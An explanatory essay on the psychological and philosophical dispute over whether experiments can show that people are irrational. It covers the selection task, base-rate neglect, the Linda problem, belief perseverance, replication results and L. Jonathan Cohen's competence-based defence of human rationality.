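# Can People Be Shown to Be Irrational? The Rationality Wars, the Principle of Charity and the Inference of Human Values

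## What is the dispute about human rationality?

The dispute about human rationality is over whether people reason badly in systematic ways, and whether any experiment could show that they do. From the 1960s onward, psychologists reported that ordinary people fail simple problems in logic and probability, and that most of them fail in the same way. Several philosophers replied that no such result could prove people irrational. Other psychologists then objected to the standard the experimenters had used to mark the answers. The dispute also matters in practice, because anyone who infers what people want from what they do, whether an economist or a programmer building a machine to do it, has to assume something about how well people plan.

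A man drives fifteen kilometres across town, and fifteen back, to fill his tank where petrol is five cents a litre cheaper. He buys forty litres and saves two euros, but the trip burns about two litres, worth more than three euros. On one reading, he wants to save money and mistakenly believes the trip does so, because he forgot to count the fuel for the drive. On another, he has made no mistake. He knows what the trip costs and wants something else from it, such as an hour alone in the car or the satisfaction of not buying from the station on his corner.

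The drive alone does not settle the matter. An observer who assumes that the man wants to save money must conclude that he has a false belief, while one who assumes that he did the sum correctly must conclude that he has an unusual desire. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig points out in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* that we explain an act by pairing a desire for some end with a belief about how to reach it, and that we usually mention only one of the two. "He stepped on the brakes to stop the car" leaves out that he thought the brakes would stop it. Many such pairs fit the same act, so the observer needs some prior view of how well the man reasons before using the drive as evidence of what he wants. Asking him would help, but his answer is also behaviour to interpret, and he may be making up a reason after the fact.

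### Three questions

The drive raises three questions. The descriptive question is how the man arrived at his decision. The normative question is whether he ought to have counted the fuel. The interpretive question is what an observer must assume about him in order to say what he believed and wanted. In *Reason and Rationality*, Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999) treat the first two as distinct research projects and add an "evaluative" project, which compares the results to determine how far actual reasoning meets the standard. To ask how rational people are is to ask for that comparison, and the answer depends on the choice of standard as much as on the data.

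The disputants often ran these questions together. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose experiments are central to the dispute, gave two groups of subjects different background figures and got nearly the same probability judgments from both. They called this a "sharp violation of Bayes' rule". *Rationality wars* (Hortal, 2025) cites the phrase as a sign of the standard they took for granted. The result is evidence of how people reason, but it is a violation only if Bayes' rule is the right standard for the task as the subjects understood it. Kahneman and Tversky knew the difference, and wrote in 1984 that the study of decisions has a normative and a descriptive side, with a tension between them.

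Their philosophical critics deliberately linked the questions. L. Jonathan Cohen thought that answering the normative question partly answers the descriptive one, because norms of reasoning rest on human intuition. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett started from the interpretive question. If an interpreter has to assume that people are rational in order to attribute any beliefs to them, then no discovery about their beliefs could show them to be thoroughly irrational.

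### The standard: logic and probability

A norm of reasoning is a rule for how people should reason, as opposed to a pattern in how they do reason. Most of the experimenters took their norms from formal theories and did not argue for them. Their view, which the philosopher Edward Stein named the Standard Picture in 1996, is that being rational means reasoning by principles from logic, probability theory and decision theory (the mathematics of choosing among uncertain outcomes). Samuels and Stich (2004), in *Rationality and Psychology*, think that most researchers in the field tacitly hold some version of it. The view is attractive because it gives fairly precise verdicts and applies the same standard to every reasoner.

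Two pieces of probability theory do most of the work in the dispute. One is the conjunction rule, the law that two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

Here $P(A)$ stands for the probability of $A$, a number between 0 and 1. If tomorrow brings both rain and wind, it brings rain, so rain with wind cannot be more probable than rain. This is a theorem about probabilities and doesn't tell anyone what to believe. Stein turned it into a norm by adding an "ought": one ought not to assign a lower probability to $A$ than to $A$ together with $B$. Critics of the Standard Picture question this step from a formal truth to a rule for forming beliefs, even though it looks trivial in this case, as Rysiew (2008) explains in *Rationality Disputes*.

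The other is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis once some evidence has come in:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not-}H)\,P(\text{not-}H)}$$

$H$ is the hypothesis, $E$ is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". $P(H \mid E)$ is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, which is the quantity one wants to know. $P(H)$, called the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence, and $P(\text{not-}H)$ is $1 - P(H)$. $P(E \mid H)$ is the probability of getting this evidence if the hypothesis is true, and $P(E \mid \text{not-}H)$ is the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is false. In many of the experiments, the prior comes from a base rate, which is how common something is in a population.

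Suppose a building has a fire on one night in a thousand. Its alarm rings on 99 per cent of nights with a fire and on 2 per cent of nights without one. Tonight it rings. The top of the fraction is 0.99 × 0.001, or 0.00099. The bottom adds the false alarms, 0.02 × 0.999, or 0.01998, which makes 0.02097 in all. The probability of a fire is therefore a little under 5 per cent. Someone who attends only to how reliably the alarm detects fires, and forgets how rare fires are, will put it far higher. (Leaving the building may still be wise, since being wrong about a fire costs so much.)

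People seldom do such sums in their heads. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that replaces the calculation. People might judge how likely a stranger is to be an engineer by how closely he resembles the typical engineer, without asking how many engineers there are. Kahneman and Tversky considered such shortcuts useful in general but liable to produce severe and systematic errors. In this literature, a bias is a systematic error, meaning that people's answers miss in the same direction instead of scattering as they would through carelessness. This definition draws on two of the three questions, because an experimenter can observe that answers lean in one direction but needs a norm to call the lean an error.

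### The principle of charity

The principle of charity, which belongs to the interpretive question, is the rule that an interpreter should read others as mostly rational, mostly right, or both. N. L. Wilson coined the name in 1959 while discussing how to decide what a proper name refers to. In 1960, W. V. Quine made the principle a maxim for translators. He thought that assertions that seem startlingly false in translation are "likely to turn on hidden differences of language". For example, if a linguist's translation has a villager denying that rain is wet, the linguist should suspect a mistake in the translation.

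Davidson strengthened the maxim into a condition on understanding anyone at all. His problem resembles the puzzle about the petrol. Whether a speaker accepts a sentence as true depends on both what it means and what she believes, and an interpreter who starts from nothing knows neither. He can begin only by assuming that her beliefs about her surroundings are mostly true. On that assumption, if she accepts a certain sentence whenever a rabbit runs past, the sentence is probably about rabbits. Davidson later called this the Principle of Correspondence. He distinguished it from a Principle of Coherence, which requires the interpreter to find the speaker's beliefs, desires and actions largely reasonable in relation to one another, because otherwise he cannot see her as an agent at all. Davidson did not confine the argument to remote languages. According to *Conceptual schemes*, in the Routledge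 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that nobody could judge that other people's beliefs differ radically from their own.

The principle of charity bears on the psychologists' experiments through its coherence requirement, which says that a person's attitudes must be largely rational. Ludwig defends this requirement and denies that experiments on reasoning could refute it. To report that a subject got a puzzle wrong, the experimenter must already suppose that she roughly understood the question, wanted to answer it, and chose her answer for a reason. Ludwig concludes that such experiments could show at most that most people fall short of some standard. But that concession allows for a lot of error, since a person could have *largely* rational attitudes and still get nearly every probability puzzle wrong.

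### From Wason to the "rationality wars"

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason published a study of the selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test an if-then rule. Most participants chose the wrong cards. Psychologists were still optimistic, though, about how well people reason about probability. Peterson and Beach reviewed 110 articles in 1967 and concluded that the laws of statistics give a good first approximation to how people draw inferences.

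Kahneman and Tversky reversed that verdict within a few years. In a series of papers between 1971 and 1974, they argued that people who judge under uncertainty do not appear to follow probability theory and instead rely on a limited number of heuristics. The heuristics-and-biases programme grew from these papers. By 2020 the 1974 paper had more than 15,000 citations and the review by Peterson and Beach had 479, according to figures that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2024), who is openly a party to the dispute, repeats in *The rationality wars*. Gigerenzer also points to a change of method. The earlier researchers typically let people learn over many trials with real random devices, while Kahneman and Tversky posed short written problems with no opportunity to learn. The two sets of results may therefore conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them.

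Many philosophers joined the dispute around 1980. Dennett had already argued that attributing beliefs to anything means treating it as an intentional system, which he took to be fully rational. Cohen (1981) asked *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* and answered no. The journal Behavioral and Brain Sciences (1981) printed the article with 29 commentaries, including ones by Kahneman, Tversky, Wason and Stich. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich (1985) said his sympathies were "squarely with the psychologists". He divided the philosophical defence of rationality into three arguments and rejected them all: that having beliefs at all requires rationality, that natural selection favours rational ways of inferring, and that norms rest on intuition, as Cohen claimed. Rysiew surveyed the field in 2008 and reported a consensus that none of these arguments obviously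 succeeds in limiting how irrational people could turn out to be.

By then the dispute was mainly among psychologists. In February 1990 Gigerenzer gave a talk to Tversky's department at Stanford on how to make cognitive illusions disappear, and he published a revised version in 1991. Kahneman and Tversky replied in *Psychological Review* in 1996, and Gigerenzer answered them in the same journal that year.

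The name "rationality wars" comes from *Ending the Rationality Wars* (Samuels, Stich and Bishop 2002), which argued that the two camps of psychologists agreed about almost everything beneath their rhetoric. The philosopher Thomas Sturm, who had used the phrase himself, told Polonioli (2017) in an interview that he would rather give it up. Gigerenzer used it in the title of his 2024 retrospective, but he rejected the claim that the camps largely agreed. In his view, the three philosophers had mistaken a normative dispute over what counts as good reasoning for a descriptive one over how well people reason. Hortal (2025) faulted both camps for supposing that a single discipline could define rationality for all the others.

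### Who stands where

Kahneman and Tversky think the experiments revealed real and systematic errors, and Stich is the best-known philosopher who agrees with them. People who hold this view differ in how strong their claims are. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein wrote in 1976 that people have not had the chance to evolve an intellect able to deal conceptually with uncertainty. In their more careful statements, Kahneman and Tversky said only that intuitive judgments are highly sensitive to resemblance, and allowed that people also use other procedures.

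Cohen, Davidson, Dennett and Gigerenzer all defend people against the charge of irrationality, but Cohen and Gigerenzer share little beyond that conclusion. Cohen accepted that people make mistakes but attributed these to slips in applying rules they have mastered, and he thought a philosopher could establish this without experiments. Gigerenzer argues that the experimenters applied too narrow a norm, and that many supposed biases work well in the environments where people use them, a standard he calls ecological rationality. Testing that second claim requires measurement. Stich's main objection to Cohen was that different people may have mastered different rules, some of them bad. If he is right, Cohen's argument fails but Gigerenzer's is unaffected, whereas evidence that a favoured heuristic predicts poorly in daily life would undermine Gigerenzer's argument but not Cohen's.

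## What errors did the experiments find, and have the findings held up?

Both sides of the dispute argue from the same few experiments. Four come up repeatedly: Wason's card puzzle, Kahneman and Tversky's problem about engineers and lawyers, their later problem about a woman called Linda, and a study in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones.

### The selection task

Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces read E, C, 5 and 4. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the following claim is true? *If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other.*

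The answer is E and 4. Only a card with a vowel on one side and an even number on the other would make the claim false. The E might have an even number on its back, and the 4 might have a vowel. The C cannot make the claim false, because the claim is only about cards with vowels. The 5 cannot either, because consonants are allowed to have odd numbers too. Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet (2012) report in *Rethinking Rationality* that most people correctly choose the E, but many also choose the 5, and a large majority do not choose the 4.

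Wason and his colleague Philip Johnson-Laird found that only five of 128 university students solved an abstract version of the puzzle, according to Stich. If the students had tossed a coin for each card, about eight of them, or one in sixteen, would have picked the right pair. Carelessness alone would not explain the mistakes, because they were not random. The two most common wrong answers were the equivalents of "E and 5" and "E alone". Some students, after seeing the card they had neglected, agreed that it made the rule false but still insisted that they had not needed to look at it.

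Wason thought people make this mistake because they look for cases that would confirm a rule and neglect those that would refute it. The psychologist Jonathan Evans later proposed a simpler explanation, that people pick the cards the rule mentions. Neither habit explains why the subject matter of the rule makes such a difference. In another experiment that Stich describes, people saw envelopes instead of cards, and the rule was that a sealed envelope has a 5d stamp on it (five pence in old British money). The logic is the same, since the envelopes to check are the sealed one and the one with a different stamp, but 22 out of 24 people got it right. Researchers have since tried many versions, and Samuels and colleagues call the results bewildering because no obvious feature separates the easy versions from the hard ones. Some evolutionary psychologists think people do well when the rule resembles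 a social bargain that someone might cheat on, but that explanation is disputed too.

### Engineers and lawyers

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and had written a short description of each. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred, and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. The experimenters promised a bonus to people whose estimates came close to those of an expert panel. One of the men, Jack, was a careful and conservative father of four who had no interest in politics and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

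Nobody can say exactly how much Jack's hobbies should count. The experiment doesn't require it, as Bayes' rule shows when written in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before reading} \times \text{strength of the description}$$

The odds here are those of engineer against lawyer. The strength of the description is how much likelier it is to fit an engineer than a lawyer, and this is the same for both groups because they read the same words. Only the starting odds differ, 70 to 30 in one group and 30 to 70 in the other. Dividing one group's final odds by the other's therefore cancels the strength of the description:

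$$\frac{70/30}{30/70} \approx 5.4$$

The final odds should be 5.4 times as high in the group with more engineers. If a description leads people in the group with 30 engineers to say 50 per cent, it should lead people in the other group to say about 84 per cent. The averages over the five descriptions were 50 per cent and 55 per cent. That difference was small but statistically reliable, so people almost ignored the base rates, but not completely.

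The clearest result came from a description of a man called Dick. He was 30, married without children, able, motivated and well liked. Kahneman and Tversky wrote the description to give no clue to his profession, so the right answers were the base rates, 30 per cent in one group and 70 per cent in the other. The median answer in both groups was 50 per cent. But when the same people were told nothing about a man, they answered 30 and 70 per cent. They knew how to use a base rate, but stopped using it when they were given even an uninformative description.

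Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people use the representativeness heuristic, judging how probable an outcome is by how well it matches the evidence. Dick resembles an engineer about as much as he resembles a lawyer, so people say 50 per cent.

They tested this idea more directly with a sketch of a graduate student, Tom W., who was orderly, rather dull and fond of science fiction. One group estimated how many American graduate students were in each of nine fields. A second group ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled their typical student. A third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them. The rankings by likelihood matched the rankings by resemblance almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement), and the fields ranked as likelier tended to be those the first group had estimated to be smaller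 (a correlation of −0.65). More than 95 per cent of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the first group had estimated that about 7 per cent of graduate students were in computer science and 20 per cent in humanities and education.

The psychology students also had little faith in the evidence. The experimenters had told them that the sketch came from projective tests, in which a psychologist infers someone's personality from responses to ambiguous material. The students' median estimate was that predictions of a person's field based on such tests would be right only 23 per cent of the time. By their own estimate, then, they should have given the sketch little weight and relied heavily on the sizes of the fields.

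### Linda

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked people to rank eight statements about her from most to least probable. Nearly nine in ten ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller." This ranking violates the conjunction rule. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement cannot be more probable.

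Tversky and Kahneman expected people to notice the problem once both statements were in the same list. When that didn't happen, they tried what they called "a series of increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to obey the rule.

| Task | Participants | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements | 88 undergraduates with no statistics | 89% |
| Rank eight statements | 53 graduate and medical students with some statistics | 90% |
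| Rank eight statements | 32 doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
| Pick the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" as the shorter statement | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Pick one statement to bet on, for a prize of $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
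| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Some of these changes answer the objection that people who see the two statements side by side might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but not a feminist", in which case they have made no error. The "whether or not" wording should rule out that reading. It lowered the share of people who broke the rule, but more than half still did. Training in statistics made no difference when the two statements were listed among six others, but it seems to have helped a good deal when people rated just the two.

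Tversky and Kahneman again explain the error by representativeness. Adding "feminist" to "bank teller" makes the statement fit Linda better but also makes it less probable. A separate group of 88 students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and their average ranks correlated at 0.98 with the average ranks for probability. When another 58 students were given an argument for each answer, 65 per cent found the argument from resemblance more convincing than the correct one. In interviews, most people had noticed that one statement included the other, but those without statistical training did not see that this settled which was more probable. One of them accepted the rule and explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

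People can evidently tell resemblance from frequency when the question makes clear which is meant. In one group, 65 per cent said being divorced more than four times was more *representative* of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic. When another group was asked which was more *common* among Hollywood actresses, 83 per cent said voting Democratic.

Expertise in the subject did not prevent errors either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors descriptions of patients and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One patient was a woman with a blood clot in her lungs, for whom shortness of breath is typical and partial paralysis is very unusual. Across the problems, an average of 91 per cent ranked a typical symptom together with an unusual one as more probable than the unusual one alone. Misreading is unlikely to explain this, because 60 of the 62 doctors who were asked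 said they had taken the single symptom to be one among others. When Tversky and Kahneman confronted another 24 doctors with the same mistake, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended it.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, examined a different kind of error in two studies with 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fakes while the experimenters gave each of them false feedback that she was doing much better than average, about average or much worse. Afterwards the experimenters admitted that they had fixed the scores in advance and showed each participant the instruction sheet that had assigned her to her group.

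The participants then estimated how well they had really done and how well they would do in future. Those given high false scores still rated themselves well above the average group, and those given low scores well below it. In the second study, other people watched the session and overheard the debriefing. Ross and colleagues found that these onlookers also kept their impressions of the participant, so vanity or hurt pride cannot be the whole cause.

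The norm in this case is that if you believe something only because of certain evidence, and the evidence turns out to be invented, you should go back to what you thought before. This norm doesn't depend on probability theory. Anderson, Lepper and Ross, who extended the research from impressions of people to general theories, thought that anyone who judges such matters would agree with it. A defender of the participants might still point out that the experimenters had just lied to them, so they had some reason to doubt the experimenters' statement that the evidence was invented.

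Ross and colleagues proposed that false impressions persist through biased attribution. A woman who hears that she is good at spotting fake notes looks for a reason, and perhaps decides that she has always been good at reading people. When she learns that her score was false, that reason still supports the belief. If this is right, explaining the process to people should help. In the second study, a fuller debriefing that explained it generally removed participants' false impressions of themselves.

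### The replication record

An experiment replicates if other researchers run it again on new people and get the same result. Whether people's answers are mistakes is a separate, normative question. Samuels and colleagues see little doubt that most of the results can be reproduced, but considerable debate over what the results imply about human rationality.

A finding's fame is only a rough guide to whether it will hold up. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports on repeats of 28 well-known experiments in social psychology and the study of judgment. Sixteen of the repeats, or 57 per cent, found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Researchers who bet on the outcomes beforehand had expected 70 per cent to do so.

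The representativeness experiments have held up better. A preregistered replication with 623 participants repeated nine problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 paper on the heuristic, and eight gave the original result. The best recent test of the Linda problem is *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021). Its 1,032 participants were each asked to imagine 100 people like Linda and say how many would fit a single description, a wording that is itself controversial. On average, people who judged "bank tellers" said about 10, and people who judged "bank tellers and feminists" said about 19. The difference was about half a standard deviation, slightly smaller than in the 2001 experiments that the study repeated.

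The same participants also read about James, a college dropout from a bohemian family who had travelled to Asia to learn crafts, but this time the effect did not appear. They estimated that about 18 in 100 people like James would be Republicans and about 15 would be both Republicans and artists. "Artist" suits James much as "feminist" suits Linda, so representativeness predicts a higher estimate for the combination than for Republicans alone. The Linda effect is real, but a well-matched detail does not always produce it, and a theory of the error needs to explain why.

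The effect also shrinks when people have a reason to think harder. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, found that significantly fewer people broke the rule than in 1983 when small payments were at stake. When people could talk the problem over, the share fell dramatically, especially as groups grew from two to three. They concluded that the error may matter little for real economic decisions. The result with payments gives that conclusion some support, but discussion may have helped only because one person who saw the point could convince the others. If four people in ten get the answer alone, 78 per cent of groups of three will contain at least one of them ($1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784$). Groups could then do much better after discussion even if individuals reason no better than the original experiments suggested.

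Base-rate neglect has turned up in many other problems, including the well-known taxicab and medical-test problems, and in *Ending the Rationality Wars* Samuels and colleagues called studies of this kind "readily replicable". *The Significance as an Extension of Representativeness Heuristic* gave students entering universities around Buenos Aires a conjunction problem and a problem from Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 work. It attributed 94 per cent of answers to the first problem and 77 per cent of answers to the second to a heuristic of the representativeness kind. The students were a convenience sample with no training in probability, so the exact figures may not carry over to other people. In *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, Chan and Feldman (2024) set out a plan to repeat the 1973 studies, which would test the engineers and lawyers finding more directly.

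Many researchers have confirmed that people do badly on the abstract version of the selection task, though some psychologists interpret the most popular choice of cards as a sensible search for information. The better performance on the envelope version has held up less well. Richard Griggs and James Cox reported in 1982 that American students, who had never come across such a postal rule, did no better with the realistic wording, although most of them solved a version about the legal drinking age. Realistic content alone isn't enough, and familiarity with the rule seems to matter.

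Most of the support for belief perseverance comes from variations on the original design. Stich wrote in 1985 that the effect had appeared in many of them, including some outside the laboratory. Success with new materials suggests that the effect isn't peculiar to suicide notes. But researchers who try a variation and find no effect often don't publish the result, so a run of published successes is weaker evidence than it looks and a poor guide to the effect's size.

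## Why did Cohen argue that no experiment could show people to be irrational?

L. Jonathan Cohen, a philosopher at Oxford, did not dispute the data. He accepted that most students turn over the wrong cards, and his reply does not depend on any finding failing to replicate. He disputed what such findings could ever establish. Some psychologists had written that the experiments had "bleak implications" for human rationality, and in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* he set out to show why they had none. His argument has five steps:

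1. The only way to justify a norm of reasoning is to systematise people's untutored intuitions about particular cases.
2. A psychological theory of reasoning competence (the rules people have mastered) idealises the same intuitions in the same way.
3. The two theories therefore contain the same rules.
4. Normal adults therefore have a competence that matches the norms.
5. The errors that psychologists observe must therefore belong to performance, meaning that something interfered when people applied rules they had mastered.

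The last three steps follow quickly once the first two are in place, so most of the argument's weight falls on those two.

### Where norms get their authority

Suppose someone doubts that she should reason by the conjunction rule. You could prove the rule from the axioms of probability theory, but she could then ask why she should accept the axioms, and why her beliefs about Linda should conform to mathematics.

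Cohen rejected two ways of answering her. He thought natural science could not supply the norms, since observing how people reason does not show how they ought to reason. He thought a proof in mathematical logic could not supply them either. Logicians can prove that a system of rules is consistent, but that doesn't show that the system fits the words people reason with. In the simplest standard logic, for instance, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so "If the moon is made of cheese, today is Tuesday" is true whatever day it is. No proof can settle whether people ought to use "if" that way in an ordinary argument, so someone has to look at examples and judge.

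Cohen called such judgments intuitions, which he described as "immediate and untutored inclinations" to judge that something is so. As Stich explains, Cohen thought that a normative theory relates to these intuitions much as a scientific theory relates to observations. The theorist looks for the simplest set of principles that accounts for most of the intuitions and tolerates a few exceptions, as physicists tolerate exceptions to the ideal gas laws. Using intuitions as evidence doesn't make logic a branch of psychology, just as using meter readings as evidence doesn't make physics a theory about meter readings. Cohen left open whether logic is about the consequences of definitions, the most general features of reality or the structure of an ideally rational set of beliefs.

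Fitting rules to judgments is known as reaching reflective equilibrium. The political philosopher John Rawls supplied the name, but Nelson Goodman had described the process in the 1950s. Goodman held that we justify an inference by showing that it obeys a valid rule, and justify the rule by showing that it yields inferences we accept. In *Is Man a Rational Animal?*, Stich quotes Goodman's admission that this "looks flagrantly circular". Goodman thought the circle was harmless because people can correct either the rule or the inference in light of the other.

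Sometimes people give up a rule because it allows an inference they reject. Traditional logic let people go from "All As are Bs" to "Some As are Bs", which seems safe when the As are whales and the Bs are mammals. But a landowner who says that all trespassers will pay a fine may be telling the truth even if nobody ever trespasses, and then it is false that some trespassers will pay one. Modern logicians dropped the rule. In other cases people keep the rule and give up the inference. A gambler who has just seen five reds in a row may feel that black is due, but if he thinks it over, he will probably keep the rule that past spins don't affect the next one and abandon the feeling. People reach equilibrium when they no longer need to revise their rules or their judgments to make them agree.

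Stich reads Goodman as claiming that passing this test is what makes a rule rational, not just a good sign that it is. Cohen's argument needs something nearly as strong, because if there were an independent way to check a rule, people's settled intuitions could fail the check.

### Competence and performance

The second premise relies on the distinction between competence and performance, which Cohen took from linguistics. Noam Chomsky had proposed that every speaker of a language has a grammar in her head, a set of rules that determines which sentences are grammatical. She cannot state most of these rules, but she relies on them when a sentence strikes her as right or wrong. The rules make up her competence. Her performance is what she actually says and judges, which also depends on her memory, attention and motivation.

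Here are a slip in speech and a slip in reasoning, each described as Cohen would describe it.

| | Speech | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The error | "The keys to the cabinet is on the table." | "All oaks are trees. Some trees lose their leaves in autumn. So some oaks lose their leaves in autumn." |
| The rule the person has mastered | The verb agrees with its subject, "keys". | The trees that lose their leaves might all be trees other than oaks, so the conclusion does not follow. |
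| What interfered | The singular word "cabinet" came just before the verb. | The conclusion is true, so the person did not check the steps. |
| How one can tell | She corrects herself when she hears the sentence again. | She rejects the same argument when it ends "Some trees have needles, so some oaks have needles." |

The speaker in the left-hand column still knows how English verbs work, and it would be odd to rewrite English grammar to allow her sentence. Cohen thought it equally odd to attribute a faulty logic to the reasoner in the right-hand column.

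People's intuitions can mislead a theorist too. Stich gives the example "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing." It sounds like gibberish but may well be grammatical. It means that what he wanted cost a certain sum, and what that sum would buy in Germany was amazing. Nested clauses strain short-term memory, so people reject a sentence that their own grammar allows. A linguist therefore has to idealise, working out what speakers would accept if memory and attention imposed no limits, rather than simply record what they do accept. On Cohen's account, a psychologist of reasoning has to idealise in the same way.

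An experiment on estimation shows how natural the distinction can be. Samuels and colleagues recount that Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The first group's median estimate was 2,250 and the second's was 512, while the right answer is 40,320. People had time for only a few steps, and those who began with the large numbers extrapolated from a larger figure. Nobody would conclude from their answers that they thought the order of multiplication matters.

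Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is harder to explain by haste. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations (presumably meaning the African share of the UN's members). The median estimate was 45 per cent when the wheel had stopped at 65, and 25 per cent when it had stopped at 10. Cohen could still call this a performance error, since hardly anyone would defend the rule "let the wheel guide your estimate". The discovery that the errors are systematic did not trouble him, because an error can be common, large and predictable and still be one that people would disown.

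### Why the two theories cannot come apart

Suppose psychologists found that normal adults who were rested, attentive and free to reconsider still judged that five reds make black more likely. Psychologists would ordinarily take that judgment to reflect the adults' competence. But according to Cohen's first premise, the same settled intuitions are the evidence for the norms. Theorists of probability would therefore have to revise the norm, and under the revised norm the judgment would not be a mistake. Cohen wrote that "a different competence, if it actually existed, would just generate evidence" for changing the normative theory.

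Stein (1994), in *Rationality and reflective equilibrium*, distinguishes a general version of this argument from a more specific one. The general version is that norms and reasoning ability cannot diverge because the same process, which starts from our intuitions about good reasoning, determines both. The specific version, which Stein considers perhaps the most sophisticated, says this process is reflective equilibrium. Someone who doubts Goodman's account of justification could therefore still defend the general version with another account, as long as intuition remained the starting point for theories of both the norms and the ability.

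The argument would also change the division of labour between philosophy and psychology. Cohen called the theory of reasoning competence "a by-product of the logical or philosophical analysis of norms". Once philosophers and logicians had worked out the norms, psychologists would need no experiments to discover what competence people have. They could still study performance, using people's slips to learn how the mind processes information. Linguists likewise study slips of the tongue without expecting to find that speakers have been getting their own language wrong.

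Cohen's argument assumes that normal people share one reasoning competence. If people differed in their reasoning as much as speakers of French and Korean differ in their grammar, systematising everyone's intuitions might produce several sets of norms. In 1981 Cohen said little about this assumption, except to suggest briefly that the competence may be innate. He later said more in a passage that Stich (1991) quotes and attacks in *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*. Cohen allowed that people might reach different and equally coherent equilibria in ethics or politics, because they may value different possible worlds. He denied that this could happen with rules of inference, because "there is only one world to be known". He also thought that everyone in the dispute believes they could in principle teach anyone else the correct rules.

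Cohen defended the argument for more than a decade. In 1983 Behavioral and Brain Sciences printed further commentaries on his article, including Kahneman and Tversky's "Can irrationality be intelligently discussed?" Cohen responded that year in *The controversy about irrationality*, and in 1984 he published a note called "Can irrationality be discussed accurately?" He restated his position in a 1986 book, *The Dialogue of Reason*, and was still answering objections in 1994, in *A reply to Stein*.

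### Four kinds of experiment

If people's competence is sound, any experimental result that seems to show otherwise must have another explanation. Cohen sorted the research into four kinds, two involving real errors by the participants and two involving errors by the experimenters.

Cohen argued that some experiments produce cognitive illusions, which resemble visual ones. Arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal to nearly everyone, but people can measure the lines and accept the result. Cohen's example in reasoning is Wason's selection task. Most people fail the version with letters and numbers but pass the one with envelopes and stamps. If they had no grasp of the logic at all, it would be hard to see how changing the subject matter could help them.

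The comparison with vision suggests that people should recognise their error once someone points it out. The hospital doctors whom Tversky and Kahneman confronted recognised theirs, but some of Wason's students kept defending their choice of cards.

In Cohen's view, other experiments test schooling or intelligence. Kahneman and Tversky asked students about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. Over a year, which hospital has more days on which over 60 per cent of the babies are boys? The smaller one does, because small samples stray further from the average. If boys and girls are equally likely, it will have about 55 such days and the larger hospital about 25. Of 95 students, 53 answered that the two would have about the same number. On Cohen's account, these students did not know a piece of statistics. It follows from simpler principles that they would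 probably accept, but mathematicians took a long time to work it out. Failing to rediscover it during an experiment is no more irrational than failing to rediscover a theorem of geometry.

In another group of cases, the experimenters have the right norm but misapply it. A father tells his daughter, "If you finish your soup, you can have ice cream." She leaves the soup and concludes that she won't get any ice cream. Logic textbooks call this inference "denying the antecedent" and count it as a fallacy, because the father did not say what would happen if she left the soup. But in that setting "if" conveys "only if", and on that reading her inference is valid. An experimenter who gives people similar sentences and marks such answers wrong is applying correct logic to a misreading of the sentence.

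Finally, the experimenters may apply the wrong norm. Cohen's leading example was the taxicab problem, in which a witness identifies the colour of a cab. He denied that people should use the city's overall mix of cabs as the base rate.

Cohen's sorting of answers needs evidence. Anyone who excuses an answer as a misreading has to show that people misread the question, and an experiment can test that. In the Linda problem, most people broke the conjunction rule even when the wording was meant to rule out the most likely misreading. Cohen would have to explain those errors in some other way, perhaps as a cognitive illusion.

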